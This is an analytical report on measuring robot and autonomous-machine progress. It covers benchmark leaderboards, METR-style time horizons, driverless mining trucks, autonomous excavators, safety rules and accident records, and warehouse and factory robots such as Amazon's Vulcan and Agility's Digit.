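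The Games also had practical events. In one, a robot had 30 minutes to plug in three cars, charge them and put the connectors back. In another, many robots arranged nameplates, printed documents and shredded paper autonomously. The official account gives no success rates for these events, so they can't yet show a trend.

### Why running improves faster than handling objects

Brian Machado, who heads the start-up Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is comparatively simple for a robot because "the floor doesn't do anything". Running is also comparatively simple, because a track pushes back in much the same way at every step, while a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently to a grip.

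This helps explain why, as Goldberg pointed out, simulated training works much better for walking and acrobatics than for handling objects. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by the group Grid Robotics, cites an experiment in which a four-legged robot learned to walk on uneven ground in about 20 minutes, with thousands of simulated copies practising in parallel. Recordings from real robots take much longer to produce. For the DROID dataset, 50 people spent 12 months collecting about 350 hours of movement.

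Better hardware also helps more directly with running than with handling objects. A lighter leg or a stronger motor takes time off every stride, but it doesn't help a robot work out how to hold a shoelace. A racing team is also free to make its robot worse at other tasks, for example by removing its hands. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Goldberg said that robots can now run a half marathon faster than a person but still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables.

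### Leaderboards for robot learning

A leaderboard ranks policies on the same set of tasks and adds new policies as developers release them. In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton compares three leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | How it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120 | NVIDIA staff run every policy in simulation | Few entrants, and NVIDIA's own model was in first place |
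| RoboArena | Volunteers compare two policies at a time on a real robot arm | Many entrants but few evaluators, so some ranks rest on few trials |
| MolmoSpaces | Simulation with a wider range of tasks, some for mobile robots | Less realistic images, and no real robots |

Another problem with RoboArena was that some volunteer teams left some of their assigned policy tests unfinished. This could bias the ranking if a team drops the comparisons its own policy is losing. NVIDIA avoids this by running every test itself, but it can test far fewer models that way.

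Real trials are expensive because somebody has to buy the robot and reset the scene after each attempt. Paxton ran a contest at Meta in which robots had to fetch objects in a home. About 60 teams entered the simulated round, but only three entries got a brief trial in a real apartment, on a $25,000 robot.

He found that no model led everywhere. The order at the top kept changing, but π0.5 stayed near the top despite being old by the standards of language models. He attributes this partly to the tens of thousands of hours of robot data used to train it.

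The Robot Intelligence Index tries to combine such rankings. It gives each model a rating s and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

P = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

so a lead of one point means winning about 73% of comparisons. Benchmarks count for more if their evaluators are independent and their scores are repeatable. By November 2026 the index covered 22 benchmarks. Of the 23 models that reached the top three on at least one of them, 13 were in the bottom half on another. A single rating can hide a great deal about what a robot can do.

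### Scores on the same test

GPT-6 Astra produced some of the largest jumps on benchmarks that already had results. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects these scores, all from simulation.

| Benchmark | Best earlier policy | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120 | 51.0% | 74.8% |
| RoboMME, tasks that need memory | 60.8% | 92.1% |
| LADDER, tasks of increasing length | 29.6% | 62.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 53.0% | 94.0%, in a different setup |

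Researchers created LIBERO-PRO because trained policies had passed 90% on an older test, LIBERO. When they changed the scenes and instructions, scores fell to around 50%, so much of the earlier progress had come from familiarity with the test. Astra's 94% came from a system that could use π0.5 as a tool.

Broader tests remain hard. Astra completed 19.0% of the tasks in RobotWorld, but none of the 11 that test moving around. It completed 23.2% of RoboQuest, where a robot has to search for what it needs.

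A rising score can also come from a change in the test conditions. Several groups have run Astra on RoboDojo:

| Setup | Success |
|---|---|
| Direct control of the gripper, with written recipes for the tasks | 22.5% |
| The recipes, experience from practice scenes, and more reasoning | 37.8% |
| Tools written mostly for the benchmark's own tasks | 46.9% |
| A few general tools, on public test layouts | 69.9% |
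| Demonstrations in the prompt and up to ten times the step limit | 81.9% |
| The general tools plus about a page of guidance per task | 85.0% |

Every row uses the same model. Some of the gain comes from better software around it, but some comes from extra help and looser limits. The first setup, in which the model's predecessor scored 0.9%, is the fairest measure of the model's own contribution. Another system's score fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when its successes were recounted under RoboDojo's normal step limit, because 97 of the 99 had come after that limit.

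Many of these tests also pause the simulation while the model computes. One group estimated that RoboDojo's limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, while the model spent an average of 55 minutes computing. In RT-Safe, a test on city routes, eight models safely completed 19.8% of hard routes when the simulation paused for them and 0.7% when it kept running.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It tracks the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this is not how long the system can run by itself.

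METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software. It pays skilled people to do most of them against the clock, runs each AI system on every task several times, and fits the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α is the system's ability, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

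METR's average β is about 0.6. With that value, a system with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds at 35% of four-hour tasks and reaches 80% success on tasks of about 24 minutes. This fits the finding in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If the same curve held for still shorter tasks, the system would reach 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

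In its updated version, METR calculated that horizons doubled about every 196 days from 2019 and every 131 days from 2023. They have grown from about four minutes for GPT-4 to more than ten hours in 2026. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains this growth by noting that small failure rates compound over long tasks. If each step fails with probability ε, a system has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% extends this horizon from about 14 steps to about 69, and halving the failure rate doubles it.

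In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Driving, the only physical skill with a published trend in the comparison, improved much more slowly, with the horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with just under two years if the horizon doubles every seven months.

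METR had to calculate the driving figure differently, using the average distance between driver takeovers from a website that gathers owners' reports and converting it to time at assumed speeds. If takeovers happen at a constant average rate, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/M), where M is the average time between them. Setting this to 50% gives a horizon of M ln 2, so a car that needs help once an hour has a horizon of about 42 minutes. Owners may use the software mainly where they expect it to work, which would lengthen the horizon. METR believes Waymo is far ahead of Tesla but lacks the data to include it.

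### Whether physical work can have such a curve

The driving method would give strange results for other machines. Baidu reported 24 hours of work per intervention for its excavators in 2021, which converts to a horizon of almost 17 hours. That is longer than METR can reliably measure for the best software systems of 2026, but an excavator that loads trucks all day is repeating a task of a few minutes at most. Under METR's rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row are still one-hour tasks. Time between interventions is useful for measuring how reliably a machine does one job, but it shouldn't go on the same chart as a measure of how complex a job the machine can do.

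METR's usual method has a different problem, because it only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. Robots can run a half marathon, which takes the best human runner 57 minutes, but they can't tie a shoe, which takes a person a few seconds. In *Roboclock* (2026), a set of timed robot tasks, the harder versions are shorter. For example, a robot has 4.7 seconds to lift a beaker after an alarm in the easy version and 1.5 seconds in the hard one.

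METR excludes a domain if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because task length then predicts difficulty too poorly. It excluded questions about videos for this reason. METR has suggested using results for each task to run a similar check on RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks.

Even in software, the relationship between human time and difficulty is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best measure for robotics. Required precision or the number of changes in contact might predict difficulty better, but that would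 need testing.

Plotting the longest task in each year's robot videos could exaggerate robots' abilities, because companies choose which videos to publish and rarely report how many attempts failed. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. On a curve with METR's average β, tasks with a 10% success rate are about 13 times as long as the 50% horizon, so a plot of videos could overstate the 50% horizon by that factor. The trend would also be wrong if companies made more attempts in some years than in others.

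The time the machine takes also matters more for robots than for software agents. METR can ignore it because AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the software tasks they complete. Robots took four to ten times as long as people on most of Holson's household challenges. In a test of general models on a real robot, tasks took about 100 times as long as they take a person, mostly because of the models' thinking time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends measuring a job by the time a skilled person needs, and reporting the robot's time and any human help separately.

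A curve for one family of jobs, such as assembling cabinets with two, four, eight and 16 screws, would be more realistic. Longer jobs in that family would repeat similar steps more times, so length should predict difficulty fairly well. Measuring even this curve would be slow. METR needs about 1,000 runs to test one AI system and can in theory finish them in a day, because software tasks run in parallel. A single robot would need 500 hours for as many runs, at half an hour each, including the time to take the cabinet apart again.

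## Working records of driverless machines in mines, farms and building sites

A working fleet repeats its task far more often than a laboratory can. During part of 2025, driverless trucks at Heidaigou and a neighbouring coal mine in Inner Mongolia made 71,000 trips and moved 7.26 million cubic metres of earth and rock, according to Soha's *Phát hiện 100 xe tải không người lái nối đuôi nhau*. Trips averaged about 102 cubic metres and 5.5 kilometres. The figures leave out failures and calls for human help, as most published records of driverless machines do. If no trip had failed, the true failure rate would probably be below one in 23,000.

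### Haul trucks in open-pit mines

Komatsu began selling driverless haul trucks in 2008, and Caterpillar followed in 2013. A control room gives each truck a loading point, a route and a place to dump. The truck finds its position by satellite, drives to an excavator, waits for its load, dumps it and comes back. It stops if its sensors, such as lidar and radar, detect something blocking the road, or if it loses contact with the network. A person then has to fix the problem, either from the control room or at the truck.

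Komatsu (2026) reports that its customers have moved over 11.5 billion tonnes with driverless trucks. Caterpillar's *Cat® Autonomy Solutions* (2026) puts its total at over 11 billion. Chinese makers started later but now have far more trucks. The Chinese figures in this table come from two state media reports, 经济日报's *无人驾驶矿卡加快规模化落地* (2026) and 央视网's *矿山生产向绿向智转型 无人驾驶矿卡海内外订单纷至沓来* (2026).

| Maker | Driverless trucks | What the number counts | Date |
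|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsu | 1,000 | Largest-class trucks commissioned since 2008 | April 2026 |
| Caterpillar | Nearly 700 | Trucks in operation | January 2026 |
| EACON | Over 3,100 | Trucks in operation | June 2026 |
| CiDi | Over 1,900 | Trucks shipped | June 2026 |
| All makers in China | About 8,500 | Systems shipped | June 2026 |
| All makers in China | Nearly 6,000 | Systems in operation | June 2026 |

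About 2,500 of the systems shipped in China were not running in June, some probably because mines had not yet put them to work. Even so, China's open-pit coal mines had only 88 driverless vehicles in 2020 and over 4,000 five years later, according to Xinhua's *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*.

Truck counts also overstate the Chinese makers' relative hauling capacity, because their trucks are smaller. International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025) notes that almost all of EACON's are "wide body" trucks, and CiDi's carry 60 to 100 tonnes. Komatsu's most common driverless model carries 290 tonnes. At 80 tonnes each, 3,100 trucks can carry about 248,000 tonnes at once, while 1,000 trucks carrying 290 tonnes each can carry 290,000.

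Mines came first because the owner controls almost everything on the road. There are no cyclists or children, the trucks repeat the same few routes all day, and one control room can decide which vehicle goes first at a junction, whereas a self-driving car has to predict what strangers will do. The work is also dangerous and hard to recruit for, as CiDi told 经济日报. The saving per truck is large because running one around the clock takes more than four full-time drivers, each working about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours.

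### How driverless trucks compare with drivers

Several Chinese mines have compared their driverless trucks with manned ones. The Yimin mine's operator gave the figure for that mine at the launch in May 2025, as 环球网 reported.

| Mine | Driverless trucks | Result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Shengli East No. 2, Inner Mongolia | 260 | About as efficient as human drivers |
| A mining company in Tangshan, Hebei | 43 | About 10% more material hauled |
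| Yimin, Inner Mongolia | 100, without cabs | 120% of the output per truck with a driver |
| Heidaigou, Inner Mongolia | 100 | 25% more efficient per haulage cycle |

The owners measured these results themselves and don't say how. A truck that doesn't stop for meals or shift changes can haul 10% more in a day without driving any faster, so even the larger gains don't show that the software drives better than a person. The lowest result comes from the largest fleet and is probably the best guide to what a mine should expect.

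Yimin has also published costs. After more than a year, its trucks had moved about 28 million cubic metres at 6.5 yuan per cubic metre, compared with 12 to 14 for conventional trucks, according to Kenh14's *Phát hiện 300 xe tải không người lái chạy êm ru*. The mine puts the saving at nearly 200 million yuan, which fits those prices. But the trucks are also electric, and they saved about 13,300 tonnes of diesel, which would have cost about 93 million yuan at an assumed 7,000 yuan a tonne. The mine also cut about 220 jobs, saving about 33 million yuan a year if each job cost 150,000. So cheap power may well explain more of the saving than doing without drivers, although the mine still has to pay for electricity. Yimin takes its power from a plant next door, and its deputy technology director considers power supply a bigger obstacle for other mines than the driving.

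Komatsu reports savings that have more to do with how the trucks drive, with tyres and brakes lasting about 40% longer and maintenance costing about 13% less, according to Krishnan on the mining website Skillings.

None of these mines reports an intervention rate, but staffing is a rough substitute. CiDi's chief executive says one specialist can remotely oversee about 100 trucks, according to Soha's *Phát hiện 1.700 xe tải không người lái*. If that is right, the average truck needs at most 36 seconds of that person's attention an hour. But remote supervision is only part of the labour. Yimin's 100 trucks replaced nearly 270 drivers but removed only 220 jobs, so about 50 people must still look after them across all shifts.

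经济日报 reports that the trucks still handle extreme weather and damaged stretches of road poorly, and that the whole system is expensive to set up and maintain. A quarry can't spread that cost over hundreds of trucks as a large mine can. Caterpillar therefore tested driverless trucks at the Luck Stone quarry in Virginia, where four 100-ton trucks work a single shift. They moved more than 3.5 million tonnes in 18 months, according to HeadTopics' *Caterpillar profitiert vom KI-Boom*. Assuming five working days a week, that comes to about 25 loads per truck per day. Luck Stone is now extending the system to two more quarries.

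### Farm machines

Fields, like mines, suit driverless machines because they are private and mostly empty, and a tractor works them in parallel passes. In 2022 John Deere presented a tractor that tills a field with nobody in the cab. The farmer brings it to the field, starts it from a phone and can then leave. If the cameras detect an obstacle, the tractor stops and waits for a person to decide what to do. Orchard sprayers made by GUSS drive themselves between the rows of trees while one person monitors up to eight of them. Milking robots have worked unattended in barns since the 1990s, with cows choosing when to enter.

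These machines do the long, repetitive part of a job. A person still has to refill the sprayer, clear a blocked plough and take the tractor along a public road to the next field.

### Bedrock Robotics

An excavator is harder to automate than a haul truck because it has to change the ground as well as cross it. The most closely reported commercial attempt to run excavators with an empty cab comes from Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company that former Waymo engineers founded in 2024. Its kit has a cab-roof rack with lidar, satellite positioning, motion sensors and eight cameras, plus a computer inside the cab.

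In 2025 Bedrock tested the kit under supervision on a 130-acre factory site in Phoenix, Arizona, with the contractor Sundt. Excavators of 20 to 80 tons scooped material from a pile and loaded it into human-driven dump trucks. Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test* reports that they moved more than 65,000 cubic yards. According to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Moves Earth With Autonomous Excavators*, Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards on the project, so the machines had moved about 9% of the total. Sundt's project manager said several very experienced operators, each with a different way of doing the job, had taught the system.

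On August 17, 2026, Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced that its excavators were working with no operator on board at three customers' sites in Texas and Nevada. The sites are a water treatment plant that Sundt is building in Nevada, an earthwork site of several million cubic yards that Champion Site Prep runs in Texas, and a 1.2-million-cubic-yard Zachry Construction project.

Kevin Peterson, Bedrock Robotics' technical chief, said the company's operator-free excavators clear earth, dig down high ground and fill low ground, prepare for foundations, and make the rough cuts that come before more detailed work (Oitzman, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*). He said the company is getting into work that needs more finesse.

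A site manager sets the plan, and the machine then works by itself. Its software checks whether it is making progress, and "it'll call home if it gets stuck", Peterson said. He added only that there is "a process for managing that". The labour saved would depend heavily on whether a person can solve the problem in a minute from an office or has to drive out and climb into the cab. Xataka's *Una empresa está creando el Tesla de las excavadoras* reports that a person also supervises the work and can step in.

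Bedrock's machines still work autonomously only in a narrow range of conditions. Its chief executive told Construction Dive that they run autonomously only in approved conditions and stop if the system detects a fault. He described night work as a future step. The company advertises a kit that a crew can fit to existing machines in a day, but in August it was using only new excavators that it had equipped and tested at its headquarters.

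Bedrock has not published how often people step in, how its machines compare with human operators, or how much material they have moved since the operators left the cabs. The size of the fleet is also unclear. *Breaking Ground with Bedrock*, a blog post by its investor Eclipse, mentions "dozens of machines", many of them still supervised. On Epoch AI's scale this is a pilot deployment, because Bedrock has real customers but no public proof yet that the machines are worth their cost. Investors still put in another $600 million in October and valued the company at $4.1 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Two Years After It Started, Self-Driving Excavators Venture Bedrock Robotics Is Worth*.

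### How much digging 65,000 cubic yards represents

Contractors estimate the hourly output of an excavator as

Q = V × k × 3600 / T

where V is the size of the bucket in cubic metres, k the fill factor (the share of the bucket that an average scoop fills), and T the cycle time in seconds for digging, swinging, dumping and swinging back. A bucket of 3 cubic metres with a fill factor of 0.9 and a cycle of 20 seconds moves 486 cubic metres an hour.

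The Robot Report converts Bedrock's 65,000 cubic yards to 49,696 cubic metres. At the ideal rate, one such machine would need about 102 hours for that volume. The table shows how sensitive this time is to small changes.

| Conditions | Cubic metres an hour | Hours for 65,000 cubic yards |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 486 | 102 |
| Bucket 70% full | 378 | 131 |
| 30-second cycle | 324 | 153 |
| Ideal, but waiting for trucks half the time | 243 | 205 |

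Digging also loosens soil, which can then easily take up a quarter more room. If the 65,000 cubic yards is the volume before digging, the ideal time rises to about 128 hours.

The headline figure from Arizona amounts to a few weeks of work for one excavator, split among several machines. That is still about 18,000 bucketfuls, compared with 25 in the loader experiment with a perfect record. It is strong evidence that the system can load trucks all day, but little evidence of how well it does without a person, because someone was supervising every machine and nobody has said how often the supervisors took over.

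For a fair comparison with human operators using this formula, Bedrock would need to release only the average cycle time, the average fill factor and the share of time spent waiting. The machine's own computer can measure all three.

### Gravis, Built and machines in China

Gravis Robotics grew out of the ETH Zurich research on training digging controllers in simulation. It sells a kit for existing machines and has adapted it to more than a dozen brands and models. According to Moneycab's *Gravis Robotics wird zum neuesten Einhorn Europas*, the company says its excavators can drive, dig trenches, do bulk digging, load trucks and manage stockpiles, and are in use on four continents. Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026) lists Manchester Airport and quarries of the cement maker Holcim among the sites.

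Gravis still plans for operators to use the cab some of the time. An operator can do the awkward part of a job manually and then return the repetitive part to the machine, and the company aims to have one person run several machines this way. Gravis reports productivity about 30% higher than with manual operation on several projects. Faster digging alone would require an excavator to cut a 20-second cycle to about 15 seconds. Digging for 52 minutes of every hour instead of 40 would give the same gain and seems the likelier explanation, although the company hasn't published its measurements.

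Built Robotics chose narrower jobs. ENR reports that the engineering company Bechtel has used Built's excavators to dig trenches on solar projects in Texas, and autonomous pile drivers on other projects. Solar farms are among the construction sites most like a mine, because the ground is open, few people are around, and the machines dig the same trench or drive the same pile hundreds of times.

China leads in driverless trucks, but there is much less to report on driverless excavators. Baidu's excavator system did well in tests in 2021. Soha reports that partly autonomous excavators are at work in some markets outside China. People in the industry told 经济日报 that driverless trucks have yet to be linked with driverless excavators and drills. Caterpillar showed five autonomous construction machines in January 2026, including an excavator, and expects to start testing on large building sites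 soon. It says that complexity "grows exponentially" from quarry to building site because every site and schedule is different.

### Safety rules and people on foot

The main international standard for autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining is ISO 17757. It requires a risk assessment that treats the machine, its positioning, the radio network and the people who supervise it as one system. This is sensible because a truck with working brakes is still dangerous if its map is wrong.

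The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 accepts either of the two basic ways to protect people on foot from autonomous mobile machines. The owner can keep people out of the area with barriers and controlled entrances, or the machine can detect them and stop. Mines have mostly relied on closed zones, in which every manned vehicle also reports its position to the control system. International Mining describes a move towards letting manned and driverless machines mix, as they already do in China.

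Bedrock relies on detection. It says that its excavators need no barriers and stop automatically if a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, until the area is clear. How close is too close depends on how quickly the machine can stop. Engineers who place safety sensors around factory machines use the rule

S = KT + C

where S is the distance at which the sensor must react, K the speed of an approaching person (1.6 metres a second for walking), T the time from detection to standstill, and C an extra allowance. If an excavator takes 2.5 seconds to detect someone and stop its swing, it has to react while the person is still at least four metres outside the reach of the bucket. With a reach of 12 metres, the machine needs a clear circle 32 metres across. On a busy site people will often walk into it, and ten stops of one minute each would cost a sixth of every hour's output.

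For a moving truck the braking distance matters most. A truck at speed v that takes a time t to react and slows down at a rate a needs

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. One Chinese maker told 央视网 that its trucks can recognise a stone ten centimetres across from more than 40 metres away. At 40 kilometres an hour, with half a second to react and an assumed braking rate of two metres per second squared, the truck stops in about 36 metres, just short of the stone. On a wet road with half the grip it needs 67.

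### Accidents

In one of the best-known accidents, two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia after heavy rain made the road slick and one slid into the other, as Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP’s Jimblebar hub* reports. One was carrying ore at 27 kilometres an hour, and the other was empty and travelling at 14. The only guidance on heavy rain in the state's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining was a general line about suspending work in bad weather. The state regulator has since told Australia's Mining Monthly that it is revising the code, partly to reflect changes in technology.

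Other accidents happened because people and the control system had different information. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a water cart. A control room operator had sent the truck right at a junction that existed in the control system but had no sign or markings on the ground. The water cart's driver, coming the other way, didn't know the truck would turn across his path. A sign could have prevented the collision, and better sensors might have made it less severe.

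Stopped trucks can also be dangerous. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two trucks that stopped, as designed, when a communications trailer failed and they lost their network. The mine sent two people to recover the trucks manually, and both trucks drove forward as the people tried to climb aboard. The regulator recommended that mines define the states in which a truck is safe to approach, make those states recognisable in the field, and consider moving stranded trucks by remote control so that nobody has to approach them. Excavators that signal for human help when stuck will eventually need the same rules.

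Partly autonomous machines have accidents too. A semi-autonomous bulldozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales hit a manned excavator and trapped its driver, who was rescued unhurt, according to *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* in Australia's Mining Monthly.

Calculating an accident rate requires both the number of accidents and the distance driven, and owners rarely publish both. The mining company Fortescue came close to doing so in 2019, after one of its driverless trucks hit another at low speed. It said its fleet had safely travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012, according to Reuters' *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*, but didn't say how many smaller collisions occurred over that distance.

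Caterpillar says that its driverless trucks have hauled their 11 billion tonnes without a reported injury. The record is impressive, even though the company counts its own accidents. Much of the benefit probably comes from having nobody in the cab, and would remain even if driverless trucks collided as often as manned ones. The crash at Jimblebar hurt nobody, but it would have put two people at risk if drivers had been on board.

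## Working records of robots in factories and warehouses

Amazon operates more than a million warehouse robots, more than any other organisation, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Most carry shelves, carts or packages. Arms that pick up goods or packages number only in the thousands, according to an interview with the vice president of Amazon Robotics in Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). A shelf-carrying robot uses floor markers to locate itself and drives under a standard shelf to lift it, while an arm has to handle whatever items are on the shelf.

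Amazon's Robin arm does a fairly easy version of that job, lifting single parcels out of a pile with suction cups. Picking unpacked goods from a crowded compartment is much harder. BTW Media reports that Robin had made three billion picks by 2024, and Amazon has reported a 98% success rate over more than 200 million parcels.

### Amazon's Vulcan

Vulcan puts products into fabric shelves and takes them out. Amazon workers shelve products by hand more than 14 billion times a year. The compartments are crowded, and elastic bands across the front keep products from falling out.

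*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot stores a product. A person checks each item and puts it on a conveyor that supplies three robots. Each robot keeps up to 32 items in a rack, so it can choose one that fits the available space. Cameras estimate the free space behind the bands, and a separate machine hooks the bands open. The gripper holds the item between two paddles, whose conveyor belts feed it into the compartment. A thin aluminium plank pushes the other contents aside while sensors measure the force.

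In 100,000 attempts, the robot stored the item correctly 85.9% of the time. In another 9.3%, it failed but kept hold of the item, losing only time. The remaining 4.8% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor, and 0.24% of attempts damaged something. The success rate was 90.7% when the space was already free and 66.7% when the robot had to sweep other things aside.

In March 2025 the Vulcan robots stored 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stored 243. Yet Inbound Logistics (2025) reported in May that Vulcan was slightly faster than the average person and three times as fast as it had been 18 months earlier. The claim that it was faster than people might come from a test on one robot, in which a new program for choosing items raised the rate from 308 an hour to 326. But even 308 is far above 224, so the test probably left out some of the delays of a normal month.

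Amazon wants the robots to work more than 20 hours a day. At 224 items an hour, one robot would store 4,480 items in 20 hours, compared with 1,944 for a person in eight hours. At the measured rates, it would also cause about 250 defects a day. If each took a minute to fix, someone would spend over four hours a day fixing them, which is why Hudson and colleagues consider defects more important than speed.

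A separate system uses suction to pick items. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, reports a 90.9% success rate for the robot, counting only the picks it attempted. The table shows the outcomes of all 6,561 requests the robot received from January to March 2025.

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot picked the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Robot found no safe way to pick it and passed it to a person | 1,246 | 19.0% |
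| Robot tried and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Trouble with the elastic bands or the system | 158 | 2.4% |

Even 71.5% overstates the robot's ability, because software had already examined photographs of the shelves and sent difficult requests to people. Without that filter, the robot failed to find a plan for more than 60% of requests. Refusing a risky pick is sensible, but the whole shelf then has to go to a person, which adds to the traffic. In about a quarter of the failed attempts, the robot pulled out a second item along with the right one.

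The trial is a poor measure of picking speed. The station handled just over 12,000 requests in six months at about six hours per weekday, or roughly 15 requests an hour, and it was broken or under repair for part of that time.

Vulcan takes over the highest and lowest compartments, so people nearby don't have to climb ladders or crouch. Hudson and colleagues estimate that giving robots the top rows would make people 4.5% faster. But faster work has risks. *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026) cites a study that found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its older ones, but 77% more minor injuries, such as strains.

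Amazon has expanded its use of Vulcan slowly. *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* (Leonida, 2025) reports that the company went from six Vulcan robots to 30 at its site in Spokane, Washington. Amazon also uses Vulcan in Hamburg and does not plan wider use until 2027. Another Amazon system, Blue Jay, coordinated several arms at one station. Amazon announced it in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to the original announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

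Amazon is also using FAR-1, a newer AI model with 62 billion parameters, in about 500 working robots and plans to have it in ten times as many in 2027, according to Infobae's *Amazon presentó FAR-1, una IA para robots* (2026). Amazon hasn't said what those robots do, so it's clear that the model is in use but not what it has improved.

### Stretch and Digit

Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers. Its arm, mounted on a wheeled base, uses suction cups to lift boxes of up to 23 kilograms. Trailers suit a robot because nobody else needs to be inside them. The logistics company DHL began using Stretch in 2023 and reports a top speed of 700 boxes an hour, or about one every five seconds. The average rate will be lower, since boxes fall and trailers run empty. But DHL agreed in 2025 to add 1,000 more of the robots, which suggests that it finds them worth the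 money.

Agility's two-legged robot Digit has one of the longest commercial records of any humanoid. At the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic crates from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). It has moved more than 100,000 crates there since 2024. Agility puts its accuracy at about 98% (Punto Informatico, *Agility svela Digit 5*).

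Handling 100,000 crates is a small amount of work. At 30 seconds per crate, it would take about 830 robot hours, while Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customers. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found three robots listed at the Georgia site and no published figure for crates per hour, uptime or human help. The 98% also applies only while the robot is "on-task", so it excludes any time the robot was stopped.

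Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362. GXO's chief executive says the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. GXO is nonetheless expanding Agility's Digit to two more sites in 2027, so it presumably believes the robots will improve. On Epoch AI's scale, Digit is in pilot deployment.

GXO is also trying other makers. In November 2026 it announced a plan with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years. The number depends on trials that start in 2027 and on whether each use meets agreed targets for productivity and safety, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The first robots outside the trials would start work in North America in late 2027. The plan is evidence of GXO's interest, but the robots shouldn't be counted as sold yet.

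### Fifteen humanoids in a parts factory

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, has published unusually detailed figures on its humanoid robots. It uses 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics at 15 workstations, where they load and move more than ten types of metal part. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that a loading cycle takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. The robots succeed more than 98% of the time. In a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and completed over 60,000 parts.

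A fixed robot arm can do a cycle in ten seconds. The case for humanoids is that small factories often switch products, and a conventional arm is hard to adapt to a new one. But these humanoids also needed adapting. At first they couldn't hold the parts steadily, and fixing this took about 15,000 practice grasps and changes to the grip force and software. Oil stains, changing light and passing workers also caused problems that had not occurred in the laboratory.

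The number of loads a machine or person completes in a day is

N = 3600H / T

where H is the hours worked and T the cycle time in seconds. A robot that takes 37.5 seconds and works 20 hours makes 1,920 loads. A worker who takes 15 seconds and works eight hours also makes exactly 1,920. So the robot can be two and a half times slower and still do a full day's work, provided that it really runs for 20 hours. With 98% success, it would also fail about 38 times a day.

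Its actual record of 60,000 parts in 1,000 hours works out to one part a minute, slower than one every 37.5 seconds. Even if the 1,000 hours are a total for all the robots, they were waiting or stopped for over a third of that time. The table shows how much the day's output depends on uptime. The first two rows use the two to four hours that most prototypes manage. The 16-hour row assumes that a robot stops for one hour after every two hours of work.

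| Hours worked a day | Loads at 37.5 seconds | Loads at one a minute | Share of a worker's 1,920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 120 | 6–10% |
| 4 | 384 | 240 | 13–20% |
| 16 | 1,536 | 960 | 50–80% |
| 20 | 1,920 | 1,200 | 63–100% |

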